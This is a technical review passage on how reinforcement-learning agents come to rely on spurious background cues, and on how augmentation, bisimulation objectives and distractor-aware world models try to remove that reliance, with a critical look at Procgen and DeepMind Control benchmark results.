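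The filter, called Interventional Boundary Discovery, relies on experiment instead of correlation. Before training, it runs the robot 80 times under a simple preset policy and 80 times with random actions, then compares how much each number changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps in the two sets of runs. It keeps any number that behaves differently when the actions are random, because the agent must be able to influence it. Agents using the filter matched those without distractors in 11 of 12 combinations of task and difficulty.

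These results don't show how much harm the reward-shaped distractors caused, because those distractors made up only 12% of the total in the medium version and 14% in the hard one, and always appeared with other kinds. The rising curves also behaved the same way in testing as in training, so an agent that had learned to use one to track time could still have done so. The experiment therefore measures how well agents learn when misleading inputs are present, not what happens when a learned association stops holding.

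In a separate experiment, a hidden random process influenced both the robot's actions and 12 distractors, which the actions did not affect. In Walker, a filter that kept the inputs most correlated with the actions let in an average of 11.8 of the 12 distractors. Interventional Boundary Discovery let in 0.2, because it chooses actions at random, which breaks their link with the hidden process.

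## How well does altering the training images work?

Augmentation means altering the training images while assuming the correct action stays the same. It raises test scores in Procgen and makes agents respond less to a change of background. But most of the gain in the best-documented experiment comes from games where cropping worked best, and cropping does not change colours or textures. Higher scores are therefore poor evidence that agents have stopped relying on scenery.

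### When an alteration helps

If the same situation appears in front of many different backgrounds during training, and the right action never changes, a policy can't do well by relying on the background. In the earlier example with two numbers, an agent had to cancel a number s using x, which is always reliable, and y, which is reliable only in training, with weights α and 1 − α. If the experimenter flips the sign of y in half of the training examples, the average squared error is

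2(1 − α)²s²

which is zero only when α = 1, so the agent learns to ignore y.

Altering the training images works only if the changes cover the variation the agent will meet in the test. If the experimenter only scales y by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, ignoring y is still best, but the error from relying on it is 600 times smaller. Training then does little to discourage this reliance, and the agent may still fail when y changes sign.

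The alterations must also preserve the information the agent needs for the task. If the experimenter also flipped x at random, the agent could not work out s. In Heist, where keys open locks of the same colour, converting the image to greyscale can make two keys of similar brightness look alike. Shifting all the colours in the image together does less harm, because each key still matches its lock.

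Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, state the requirement formally. If f is the alteration and ν its random settings, such as the size of a shift, then

π(a | s) = π(a | f(s, ν)) and V(s) = V(f(s, ν))

Mirroring an image usually breaks the first condition, because it reverses the meaning of left and right. Rotating it breaks the condition in a platform game but is less of a problem in CaveFlyer, where the player steers a ship by turning it.

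### The main methods

Raileanu and colleagues chose from eight alterations.

| Alteration | Effect on the image | Effect on the colours and textures of the scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Shifts the whole image by up to 12 pixels in each direction | None |
| Flip | Mirrors the image | None |
| Rotate | Turns the image | None |
| Cutout | Covers a random rectangle in black | Hides a part |
| Cutout-colour | Covers a random rectangle in a random colour | Hides a part |
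| Greyscale | Removes colour | Removes colour, keeps patterns |
| Colour jitter | Shifts colours and brightness | Changes colour, keeps patterns |
| Random convolution | Replaces each pixel with a random mixture of the pixels around it | Changes both |

RAD (Laskin et al., 2020) trains the agent directly on images altered in these ways. Rand-FM (Lee et al.) puts a layer with random weights in front of the network to change colours and textures, and trains the network to produce similar features for the original and altered images.

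Mixreg blends two training images and blends their training targets in the same proportion. With a mixing weight λ,

image = λ × image₁ + (1 − λ) × image₂

target = λ × target₁ + (1 − λ) × target₂

The mixture encourages the network's output to change smoothly between situations. It has no special effect on scenery, because it also blends the characters and obstacles.

IBAC-SNI leaves the image unchanged and adds noise to the features the encoder extracts from it. It also penalizes the encoder for passing on information about the image, which encourages the encoder to keep only useful details. It limits the noise during play so that the agent can still act reliably. The penalty applies to both details that are useful everywhere and details that are useful only in the training levels, with no way to separate them.

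### Why altered images can mislead PPO

PPO's update depends on ρ, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If an experimenter simply replaces the original image with an altered one, as RAD does, the ratio becomes

ρ = π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose an agent jumps 60% of the time in some situation but would jump 90% of the time if it saw the cropped image. Before any training on this example, ρ is already 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the jump turned out well, PPO's limit of 1.2 on ρ stops the example from contributing to the update, as though the policy had already changed too much.

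Using the altered image in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio doesn't solve the problem, according to Raileanu and colleagues. The agent chose its action after seeing the original image, so the old policy's probabilities for the altered image are the wrong ones to use.

Their method, DrAC (Data-regularized Actor-Critic), leaves PPO's objective alone and adds two penalties:

G_π = KL[ π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s, ν)) ]

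G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s, ν)) )²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r (G_π + G_V)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If the agent jumps 60% of the time on the original image and 30% on the altered one, and otherwise stands still, G_π is about 0.19. Training adjusts only the predictions for the altered image and treats those for the original as fixed. The weight α_r is 0.1. *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the same two penalties.

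The value penalty directly affects the black and blue Ninja levels that start alike but differ in value. If an alteration makes the black screen look like the blue one, the penalty pushes the two value estimates together. The value function then becomes somewhat less accurate on the training levels, and the shared encoder is under less pressure to represent the colour.

In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD did much worse than plain PPO when it used greyscale or random convolution. DrAC did as well as PPO or better with the same alterations.

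### Procgen scores

When Raileanu and Fergus introduced DAAC and IDAAC, they included four of these methods in their comparison. The four methods' scores, with PPO set to 100, were as follows.

| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |

UCB-DrAC, a version of DrAC that chooses the alteration automatically, did best of the four on the full range of levels, but DAAC and IDAAC both scored above 160.

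Rand-FM's low average doesn't prove that changing textures is a bad idea, because Raileanu and colleagues ran it with settings tuned for CoinRun. It beat PPO in that game by 9.3 to 8.5 but failed badly in some others, scoring 0.6 in BigFish, where PPO scored 4.0.

IBAC-SNI's average is harder to trust. In Heist it scored 4.8 on its training levels and 9.8 on the full range, and in Maze it scored 8.2 and 10.0. An agent has no obvious reason to play unfamiliar levels twice as well as familiar ones, so these figures may contain an error. IBAC-SNI's Heist score is 408% of PPO's, while its average over the other 15 games is about 83%.

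Raileanu and colleagues also tested which parts of DrAC matter. For the first four rows below, they used whichever of the eight alterations did best on each game's test levels, which gives these versions an advantage a real user wouldn't have.

| Version | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties (DrAC) | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| Policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| Value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
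| Altered images without penalties (RAD) | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| Both penalties, random choice of alteration | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| Both penalties, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |

Choosing alterations at random removed nearly all the benefit, which is consistent with the requirement that an alteration suit the task. It is less clear that the penalties help. DrAC scored about 7 points more than RAD, but the standard deviations over ten runs were around 10 points, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. RAD also outscored both versions of DrAC that used a single penalty.

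### Cropping did most of the work

UCB-DrAC treats the eight alterations as slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each update, it picks the alteration with the highest value of

Q(f) + c √( log t / N(f) )

Q(f) is the agent's average score after the last ten updates that used alteration f, N(f) is the number of times the method has picked f, and t is the number of updates. The second term, with c set to 0.1, favours alterations that the method has rarely tried.

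UCB-DrAC chooses alterations based on performance on the training levels. If an agent gains reward there by recognising scenery, an alteration that removes the cue may lower its score, and UCB-DrAC would then tend to avoid the alteration the agent needs. It still settled on colour jitter in Ninja, but only after about 15 million steps. In Dodgeball it settled on cropping much sooner. Raileanu and colleagues plot its choices only for these two games, but they list the alteration that worked best with DrAC for each game.

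| Best alteration | Games |
|---|---|
| Crop | BigFish, StarPilot, FruitBot, Plunder, Chaser, Dodgeball, Heist, Leaper, Maze |
| Colour jitter | Ninja, Climber, Miner |
| Random convolution | CoinRun, Jumper |
| Flip | BossFight |
| Rotate | CaveFlyer |

Cropping worked best in nine of the 16 games. A desert background is still recognisable after cropping, so an agent that has linked deserts with short levels can keep using that link. Cropping also shifts the character and the background together, so if a particular cloud above the character marks a coming gap, it still does after the shift. Cropping does stop the agent from relying on a background pattern's exact position on the screen, but it also stops the agent from relying on the exact positions of enemies and walls.

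On the full range of levels, DrAC averaged about 154% of PPO's score in the nine games where cropping worked best, and about 115% in the five where colour jitter or random convolution worked best. The cropping games account for about five-sixths of DrAC's total gain. The paper lists PPO's Dodgeball score as 11.7, but only 1.7 is consistent with the published averages.

The five colour and texture games are still worth examining because four of them are platform games that show only part of the level, where scenery can help a value function most. If the alterations worked by removing a cue that held only in training, the generalization gap should have narrowed.

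| Game | PPO, training | PPO, full range | DrAC, training | DrAC, full range | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8.8 | +0.1 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Ninja | 7.4 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 7.0 | +0.3 |
| Climber | 8.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Miner | 12.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 9.8 | −1.0 |

The gap between scores on the training levels and scores on the full range narrowed only in Miner. In the platform games, both scores rose by about the same amount. The alterations more likely helped there by making it easier to learn amid varied scenery, which Ko and Ok found to slow learning in these games, than by removing a false reward cue. A false cue is still possible, since an agent that plays better overall can also have a wider gap.

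### How far the policy shifts when the background changes

Raileanu and colleagues measured the agent's response to scenery more directly. They replaced the background in images from training levels with one from another Procgen game and compared the agent's action probabilities before and after. The layout stayed the same, so the probabilities should have too. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all the games, where zero means no change.

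| Method | Shift in the policy | Matching situations, two-way | Matching situations, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.25 | 20.5% | 12.7% |
| RAD | 0.19 | 24.4% | 15.9% |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.16 | 27.7% | 17.3% |

UCB-DrAC reduced the shift by 36%. As in Raileanu and Fergus's test, though, some of the measured shift may be from one button to another that does the same thing.

The other two columns report tests of the features instead of the actions. In the two-way test, the researchers took a moment of play, found the moment with the most similar features in a version of the level with another background, and then found the closest match to that moment in the original. If this second match was within one step of the starting moment, the features had matched the situation despite the new background. The three-way test adds a third sequence of play. Even with UCB-DrAC, nearly three-quarters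 of the moments failed the two-way test.

These results are the best evidence that augmentation makes Procgen agents less sensitive to backgrounds. They don't show that it removes a learned link between background and reward, because the replacement backgrounds came from other games and the agent had never seen them in training. They also don't show how much the remaining sensitivity lowers the agents' scores. Agents trained with augmentation can probably still tell levels apart, since augmentation changed the level information that Garcin and colleagues measured only a little.

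### Shifting features instead of pixels

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) applies the alteration inside the network. Its method, CLOP, works on the output of the last convolutional layer, a small grid in which each cell holds a list of features for one region of the image. During training, CLOP goes through the cells in random order and, with probability α, swaps each cell's entire list of features with a neighbour's. CLOP has no effect during testing.

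Bertoin and Rachelson expect the swaps to weaken false links between background and reward, because the agent should usually take the same action if an enemy appears one cell to the left, and moving a piece of background makes no difference. But the swaps don't remove anything from the grid. A feature that responds to desert walls still does so after CLOP moves it, and the policy can still recognise the theme. In the standard Procgen network, the grid is 8 by 8 cells for a 64 by 64 pixel image, so one swap moves a feature by about eight pixels. The effect is much like cropping, except that neighbouring features can move in different directions.

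CLOP raised the average test score by about 40% over Bertoin and Rachelson's own PPO agents. Half of that came from BigFish, where the score rose from 4.3 to 19.2, and the average gain in the other 15 games was 20%. The generalization gap narrowed in every game except Leaper. In CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder it narrowed even though the test scores fell, because the training scores fell further.

Bertoin and Rachelson placed CLOP only in the policy's part of the network. They argue that a value function that memorises the training levels does no harm, because PPO uses it only on those levels. But the policy and value function still share an encoder, which is trained partly on value errors, so the problem Raileanu and Fergus described remains.

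Bertoin and Rachelson also compared CLOP with ordinary augmentation in three games on the hard setting, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps. Cutout and cutout-colour often did worse than plain PPO. This may be because a random rectangle can cover an enemy as easily as a piece of sky, removing information the task needs. However, cutout improved play on unseen levels in Bertran and colleagues' CoinRun experiment.

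The full CLOP agent's saliency maps concentrated on small areas of the image, but so did those of PPO agents that played worse. An agent can evidently focus on a few areas and still use the information there badly, which is a reason to be careful with saliency maps as evidence.

### Do the Procgen rankings hold up?

A PPO-normalized score depends heavily on how well the PPO baseline performs. Bertoin and Rachelson's PPO agents scored 36.1 in StarPilot and 6.9 in Chaser, while Raileanu and Fergus's scored 24.9 and 3.5. On Raileanu and Fergus's scale, Bertoin and Rachelson's plain PPO would average about 123, well above Mixreg's 114.6.

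Measured against this stronger PPO, UCB-DrAC's published scores average only about 111. UCB-DrAC does better in eight games, worse in seven and the same in Climber. The comparison is a little unfair, because UCB-DrAC might also have improved if Raileanu and colleagues had built it on the stronger version. Still, a difference between two runs of PPO can be more than half as large as the gain credited to augmentation.

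Averages of ratios also give a lot of weight to games in which PPO scores close to zero. In Raileanu and Fergus's results, UCB-DrAC scores 4.2 in Dodgeball to PPO's 1.6, which counts as a gain of 163%, while its 30.0 in StarPilot to PPO's 24.9 counts as a gain of only 20%. BigFish, Dodgeball, Chaser and Plunder account for most of UCB-DrAC's lead, and cropping was the best alteration in all four. In the other 12 games, UCB-DrAC averages about 110% of PPO's score.

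*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) uses sounder statistics to compare methods on Procgen. Alongside the mean, it gives the median and the interquartile mean, which a few extreme results can't dominate, with 95% confidence intervals. These statistics don't correct for unequal baselines, though, and its PPO baseline differs again, scoring 2.9 in BigFish. UCB-DrAC's score of 9.2 in that game is therefore 317% of PPO's score in this comparison, 249% in Raileanu and Fergus's and 214% in Bertoin and Rachelson's.

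Tuning can also change how methods rank. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that reproducing the published scores of DAAC and IDAAC required different settings for different games. With the same settings for every game, DAAC did better than IDAAC, the reverse of the published order.

The 2020 Procgen competition is a useful check because every team had the same limits. In its generalization track, agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps, and the organizers scaled each game's score between a fixed minimum and maximum so that no game dominated. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* reports that the winning team tried shifts, flips, rotation, greyscale and coloured cutout, and found that random shifts worked most consistently. Another team had to leave a fair share of the images unaltered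 to keep its policy stable.

The runner-up found that augmentation didn't help. The team instead tuned PPO carefully, enlarged the network and added a penalty on large weights. It scored 0.529, compared with 0.608 for the winner and 0.200 for the organizers' PPO baseline. Because the team more than doubled the baseline score without altering any images, its result suggests that part of augmentation's usual advantage comes from comparison with a poorly tuned PPO.

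Changing how often an agent practises each level can produce similar gains. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method that favours the levels from which the agent has most left to learn. It reports that this improves test scores as much as UCB-DrAC does, without altering the images. Combining the two methods raised the average test score to 76% above PPO's. The gains roughly add together, so the methods probably help in different ways, and a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which weakness a method has fixed.

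### Stronger alterations in continuous control

The control benchmarks show more clearly that cropping doesn't make an agent robust to new scenery. In the Distracting Control Suite, SAC learned the tasks well only with cropping, and even then it scored about two-thirds lower when backgrounds, colours and camera all varied.

Raileanu and colleagues tested UCB-DrAC on four control tasks with video backgrounds, and it outperformed both PPO and RAD. Cropping was again the best of the eight alterations. Raileanu and Fergus note that the results cover all the backgrounds, with none held back for testing. The experiment therefore shows that agents learned better amid distractions, but not whether they could cope with new ones.

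Later methods for control use stronger alterations. One of the most common is overlay, which blends each training image with an unrelated photograph:

altered image = (1 − β) × original + β × photograph

This covers more of the variation in a natural video than a crop or a change of colour does. But it can make training unstable in algorithms such as SAC, which calculate their training targets from their own value estimates. If Q is the estimated value of taking an action in a given situation, the target, leaving out SAC's bonus for exploration, is

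y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. If the photograph changes Q(s′, a′), the target varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the task.

SODA, the method introduced with the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, avoids this by keeping overlaid images out of policy learning. It uses them only to train the encoder, which has to give the altered image features that predict those of the original. SVEA trains the value function on both images but calculates the target from the original alone:

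loss = ½( Q(s, a) − y )² + ½( Q(f(s), a) − y )²

SADA extends this approach to the policy, which also trains on altered images while its value estimates come from the originals. Like DrAC, all three methods require the prediction from an altered image to match the prediction from the original.

Augmentation may still leave an agent with unhelpful features. In *DR2* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested agents trained with three methods, CURL, DrQ-v2 and PlayVirtual, on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. They set random selections of each agent's features to zero and measured its score again. In many cases the agent scored higher with features missing, which they take as evidence that harmful information remained. Some of the many random selections should raise the score by luck, so the evidence would be stronger if the same selections had helped again in fresh trials. The harmful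 features also may not represent scenery, since the standard version of this task has a plain, unchanging backdrop.

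## Can a training objective make the network discard the background?

With augmentation, the experimenter decides in advance which changes to an image don't matter. A training objective can instead encourage the network to learn this from the agent's experience, by favouring features that affect future rewards. Several such objectives have helped agents ignore unrelated video. However, most of them define relevance by reward, so the network can keep a background that happens to predict reward in the training levels. Much of these methods' success also seems to come from their simpler parts.

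### Merging situations with the same future

Bisimulation is a rule that counts two situations as alike if they give the same rewards and lead to alike situations. In practice, researchers use a distance that is zero for such pairs and grows as their futures diverge. For situations i and j, and a constant c between 0 and 1, it is

d(i, j) = max over actions of [ (1 − c) |R_i − R_j| + c W(P_i, P_j) ]

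The formula doesn't include the pixels. R_i is the reward for taking the action in situation i, and P_i gives the probabilities of the situations that can follow. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance d it moves.

Suppose the character is standing next to the coin, once in front of a desert and once in front of a forest. Moving right earns 10 points and ends the level, while standing still earns nothing and changes nothing. If the character moves right, the rewards match and both levels end, so the expression in brackets is 0. If it stands still, the rewards match again and the agent faces the same two scenes, so the expression is c × d. The distance must therefore satisfy

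d = max(0, cd)

Because c is less than 1, the only solution is d = 0, and the two scenes count as one.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this rule into a training objective called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Finding the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC compares what happens under the agent's current policy. For two images with features z_i and z_j, it minimizes

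J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γW₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the features. P̂ is a learned prediction of the next features, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to calculate for such predictions. Suppose the encoder places the desert and forest scenes 3 units apart as the agent takes the coin. The other two terms are zero, so the loss is 9, and training pulls the two sets of features together. DBC also trains the encoder on the value errors of SAC, the algorithm that learns the policy, which still pushes the encoder to record whatever helps predict value.

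Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on DeepMind Control tasks, with ten runs of each. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a world model that reconstructs images, generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC maintained its scores while those of the other methods began to fall. With natural video backgrounds, DBC did much better than the rest. An agent trained with the circles also still worked when the background was video. In a driving simulator with changing clouds and light, DBC drove an average of 179 metres after 100,000 training steps, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next features. These results come from only three runs. None of the experiments tied the background to reward.

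### Why a reward-predictive background survives

Zhang and colleagues prove that exact bisimulation features contain only the causes of present and future reward, and conclude that these features are robust to spurious correlations. But the proof concerns the true rules of the task, and an encoder trained on a few levels has no evidence that a background and a reward can occur separately.

The two Ninja levels that open alike, the black one 24 steps long and the blue one 50, show what happens. DBC treats the image, in practice a few recent frames, as a complete description of the situation. If each screen leads to only one future, DBC's target distance between them is the discounted sum of the differences in reward along the way. The rewards differ at the end of the black level and again at the end of the blue level, so

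d = 10 × 0.999²⁴ + 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.76 + 9.51 = 19.27

The values of the two screens differ by only 0.25, but DBC's target distance between them is more than 70 times that. DBC therefore pushes the encoder much harder than value estimation does to record the scenery.

A more careful approximation wouldn't solve this. For the exact distance, with c at least as large as the discount factor, the best achievable values V satisfy

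|V_i − V_j| ≤ d(i, j) / (1 − c)

Two situations with different values can't have a distance of zero, so a perfect bisimulation encoder must represent them differently. Training on more levels can help. If black and blue levels are equally likely to be long, and the opening screens give no other clue, both colours lead to the same mixture of futures and the distance falls to zero. But more levels can't remove an association built into the generator, such as Obstacle Tower's link between theme and floor.

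This tendency to keep levels apart fits a result from Garcin and colleagues. They found that MICo, a relative of bisimulation, made the PPO actor's features contain more information about the level, though not necessarily about its scenery.

Comparing scenes under the current policy can also make the encoder keep scenery that the policy ought to ignore. If the agent jumps in front of a desert and waits in front of a forest, the two futures differ even when the layouts match. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) shows that a distance computed this way is guaranteed to filter out irrelevant variation only if the policy doesn't respond to it. Even an optimal policy may respond, for instance by using the background to choose between two equally good routes.

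Sparse rewards are a problem too. Until the agent first reaches the goal in Ninja, every reward is zero, and an encoder can reduce J to zero by giving all images the same features. Newer designs may have the same problems. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, applies the same policy-based rule to a world model that predicts features instead of pixels.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Policy similarity embeddings, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021, replace the difference in reward with a difference in the best action:

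d(i, j) = D(π*_i, π*_j) + γ W(P_i, P_j)

Here π* is the best policy, and D measures how much its choices differ between the two situations. A second objective then trains the encoder to give similar features to situations that are close under this distance.

This removes one reason for the network to record scenery. If the agent only has to run right in both Ninja levels, and the end of a level doesn't count as a different action, the distance between the two opening screens is zero, even though one level takes twice as long as the other.

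But the distance also counts differences in later actions. Suppose the black level needs a jump at step 10 and the blue level needs one at step 15. If D is 1 whenever the best actions differ, the distance between the opening screens is about 2 at a discount factor of 0.999. The network can then retain the background because it predicts when the agent will have to jump. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the distance to about 0.55, but the objective still puts some pressure on the network to tell the levels apart.

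The method also depends on where the best policy comes from. A policy optimised for one training level would include moves that are safe only in that level, like the running jump that Bertran and colleagues' speedrunner takes. Comparing actions would then teach the encoder to recognise the level. Policy similarity is less sensitive than bisimulation to differences in reward, but it doesn't prevent an agent from using scenery to identify a level.

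### Giving the background its own model

World models that reconstruct images encode the background partly because it takes up so much of the image. An 84 by 84 colour image contains 21,168 numbers, while the reward is a single number. If a robot covers 5% of the image and every pixel starts with the same average error, drawing the robot perfectly removes 5% of the reconstruction error, while halving the error in the background removes 47.5%.

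Freed and colleagues identify another cause in the design of Dreamer, the family of world models that includes DreamerV3. Dreamer is built on the assumption that its current features contain all the information past images hold about the present one. If earlier frames of a video help predict the next frame, the features have to carry that information forward, whether or not the task needs it.

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), a 2021 method by Fu and colleagues, uses a second world model, the distractor model, to represent the background. Each model generates an image, and a learned mask combines the two. The task model also learns to predict reward, while training discourages the distractor model from encoding information that predicts it. This suits a background video unrelated to reward. But if desert walls predict reward in the training levels, the objective pushes them out of the distractor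 model and into the task model.

Denoised MDPs, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, are designed to keep information that is both relevant to reward and controllable by the agent. In principle, this could exclude a desert theme, because no action changes it. A scrolling background would be harder to exclude, since it moves when the character moves and can also predict reward.

Neither method does well in Freed and colleagues' comparison on two robot-arm tasks with real indoor scenes in the background.

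| Method | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA | 13.8 million | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDPs | 7.5 million | 155 | 71 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 |
| DreamerV3 | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |

The scores are for 100,000 training steps. DreamerV3 reconstructs the whole image and still did better than TIA and Denoised MDPs, which both separate out the distractors. This doesn't show that separation is harmful, because those two methods build on older versions of Dreamer. Freed and colleagues also copied the scores for TIA, Denoised MDPs and HRSSM from an earlier paper, and the scores for the first two are averages of only three runs. DreamerV3 also had an advantage over VIBES, because it had about 203,000 interactions with the task and VIBES had 100,000.

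### Replacing pixels with an adversary

VIBES, Freed and colleagues' own method, replaces the image reconstruction in a Dreamer-style world model with a variational form of bisimulation. Let z_t be the features at step t, a_t the action and r_t the reward. Training maximizes the average of

Σ [ log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | full history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t) ]

The first term measures how well the world model predicts the next features from the current ones. The second uses an adversary, q, which makes the same prediction but also uses all the earlier images. If the encoder has lost information useful for predicting later features, the adversary predicts better than the world model and the objective falls. The last term requires the features to predict reward.

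Freed and colleagues prove that the best solutions group situations by a bisimulation rule if these predictions can be exact and the training data cover every possible history and action. Two hundred training levels are very far from covering every history. The proof also doesn't show that the encoder will discard anything, because an encoder that recorded every past image would satisfy the same conditions.

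Instead, a limit on the features pushes the encoder to discard information. The features are 50 numbers that form a vector of fixed length, plus a small amount of noise, so they can carry only a limited amount of information. The encoder can therefore keep only some details, and these can include a background that predicts reward.

Freed and colleagues trained VIBES for 500,000 steps on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which the background, colours and camera change. The training backgrounds came from four videos and the test backgrounds from four others. They tested which parts of the objective mattered by removing the adversary in one version and replacing it with pixel reconstruction in another. Each score is the average of five runs.

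| Task | VIBES | Without the adversary | With pixel reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 844 | 593 | 144 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 696 | 658 | 543 |
| Cheetah Run | 489 | 436 | 469 |
| Finger Spin | 670 | 469 | 347 |
| Reacher | 930 | 925 | 360 |
| Walker Walk | 574 | 556 | 639 |
| Average | 701 | 606 | 417 |

Reconstruction lowered the average by 284 points, though it made little difference in Cheetah Run and raised the score in Walker Walk. Removing the adversary lowered the average by 95 points. The agent without it still has an encoder with limited capacity that learns to predict rewards and its own next features, and it averaged more than every earlier method in the comparison, including HRSSM at 599. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the new adversarial term. However, the adversary made learning more reliable in Turn Faucet, where the version without it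 scored 365 and failed to learn in two of six runs.

The researchers also recorded ten sequences of movement in Reacher and rendered each one in front of ten videos to check what the features contained. The features changed with the positions of the arm and target but very little with the video. In a separate check, the encoder gave similar features to scenes in which the arm and target had rotated together, which makes sense because the same movements solve the task.

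Freed and colleagues didn't test whether VIBES had linked any of the four training videos to reward, so their results show that it filters out much irrelevant video, but not that it can ignore a video that predicts reward.

### Subtracting what every action shares

Another way to identify irrelevant motion is to ask whether it would have happened whatever the agent did. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, use this idea in a world model that learns without rewards or image reconstruction. It predicts the next features as

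ẑ′ = B(z) + [ Δ(z, a) − average of Δ(z, a′) over actions a′ ]

B predicts what happens regardless of the action, and the part in brackets predicts what the chosen action changes. Suppose a passing object adds 5 to a feature, while the agent's own movement subtracts 1 if it goes left and adds 1 if it goes right. The feature then increases by 4 or 6, with an average of 5. The part in brackets is therefore −1 for left and +1 for right, which excludes the passing object's effect. With continuous actions, the program estimates the average from 16 sampled actions.

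The subtraction keeps distractors out of the action part but doesn't remove them from the network. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses ten lanes of traffic, a linear model could recover none of the traffic's state from the action part, but it could account for about 87% of the variation in that state using the full features. A value function trained on the full features could therefore use the distractors to predict reward.

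Li and colleagues' clearest result for behaviour comes from a 13-by-13 grid of four rooms, where an agent must reach a goal. They added coloured cells that moved one column at each step. After 100,000 training steps, the agent with the split model reached the goal in 92% to 93% of attempts with 10 to 60 moving cells. With 30 cells, its success rate was 92%, against 57% for an agent with a standard model. They credit this improvement to splitting the prediction in two, not to the subtraction.

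Li and colleagues also tested three DeepMind Control tasks with 16 squares moving across the image, training the models for 50,000 steps. The action part accounted for 25% to 53% of the variation in the change that the agent caused, compared with 0% to 13% without the subtraction. But the better features didn't produce better control. When they trained models for 200,000 steps on Reacher and used them to plan, the agent got within 0.3 of the target in 10% of attempts, while random actions succeeded in 57%. They suspect that the model's predictions drift too far from reality over several steps.

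The method fails when distractors move with the agent. In the grid, the researchers made the coloured cells copy the agent's displacement instead of moving independently. The action part then gave no information about the agent's own effect, and success rates fell to 55–57% for every version of the model. In the example above, an object that moves left when the agent moves left would remain after the subtraction. Scrolling scenery in a platform game, such as the clouds in *Sonic*, should cause the same problem, because its movement depends on whether the character runs, waits or turns back.

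### Training with a correlation, then breaking it

Most of these experiments use distractors that have no deliberate connection with the task. In their 2023 work on conditional mutual information, Dunion and colleagues instead trained agents on continuous-control tasks in which colour was correlated with task-relevant features, then tested them after changing that correlation. Such a test can expose a false cue more clearly than a new background can, because only the pairing of colour and features has to change.

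Their objective is designed to put different properties of the scene into separate features. A common way to do this is to reduce the mutual information between features, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. This goes wrong if the properties are correlated in the training data.

Suppose half of the training episodes usually show a red robot starting on the left, and the other half a blue robot starting on the right. Within each half, the usual colour and the usual position each appear in 95% of episodes, independently of each other. Across all episodes, colour and position then match the red-left or blue-right pattern 90.5% of the time, and their mutual information is about 0.55 bits. Features that recorded the two properties accurately would have the same mutual information, so an objective that forced it to zero would have to distort at least one of them.

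Within either group, however, colour says nothing about position. The conditional mutual information, which measures the remaining connection once the group is known, is therefore zero:

I(colour; position | group) = 0

An encoder can satisfy this condition while recording both properties accurately in separate features. A later change of colour then need not affect the feature that records position.

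Dunion and colleagues report that this improved learning while the correlation was in place and performance after it changed. Their method addresses the spurious correlation more directly than bisimulation does. But it separates colour from the other features without discarding it, so a policy can still use colour if that helps during training. If colour and position always matched exactly, you couldn't tell from the training data which of them mattered, as in the two-number example based on Song and colleagues' work.

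This is a different kind of independence from the one in IDAAC, whose adversarial term hides the order of images within an attempt.

### How much does the distance itself contribute?

Luo and colleagues compared five methods based on behavioural distances, including DBC and MICo, with SAC and DeepMDP, which don't use them. They trained agents for about 2 million steps on 20 DeepMind Control tasks in which the agent receives a list of numbers and 14 in which it receives images. They added random numbers to the lists and put photographs, videos or random pixels behind the robots in the images.

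DBC consistently did worst, and it also came last in Freed and colleagues' separate comparison, averaging only 68 points on the Distracting Control Suite. SimSR did best on most tasks where the input was a list of numbers, and RAP did best on most tasks where it was an image. Both use a behavioural distance, but SAC and DeepMDP were also strong, although earlier papers often left them out.

Some earlier tests were also easier than they looked. Many papers used black-and-white video as the distraction, but Luo and colleagues found that SAC and DeepMDP did almost as well with it as with a plain background. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a method is especially good at ignoring scenery.

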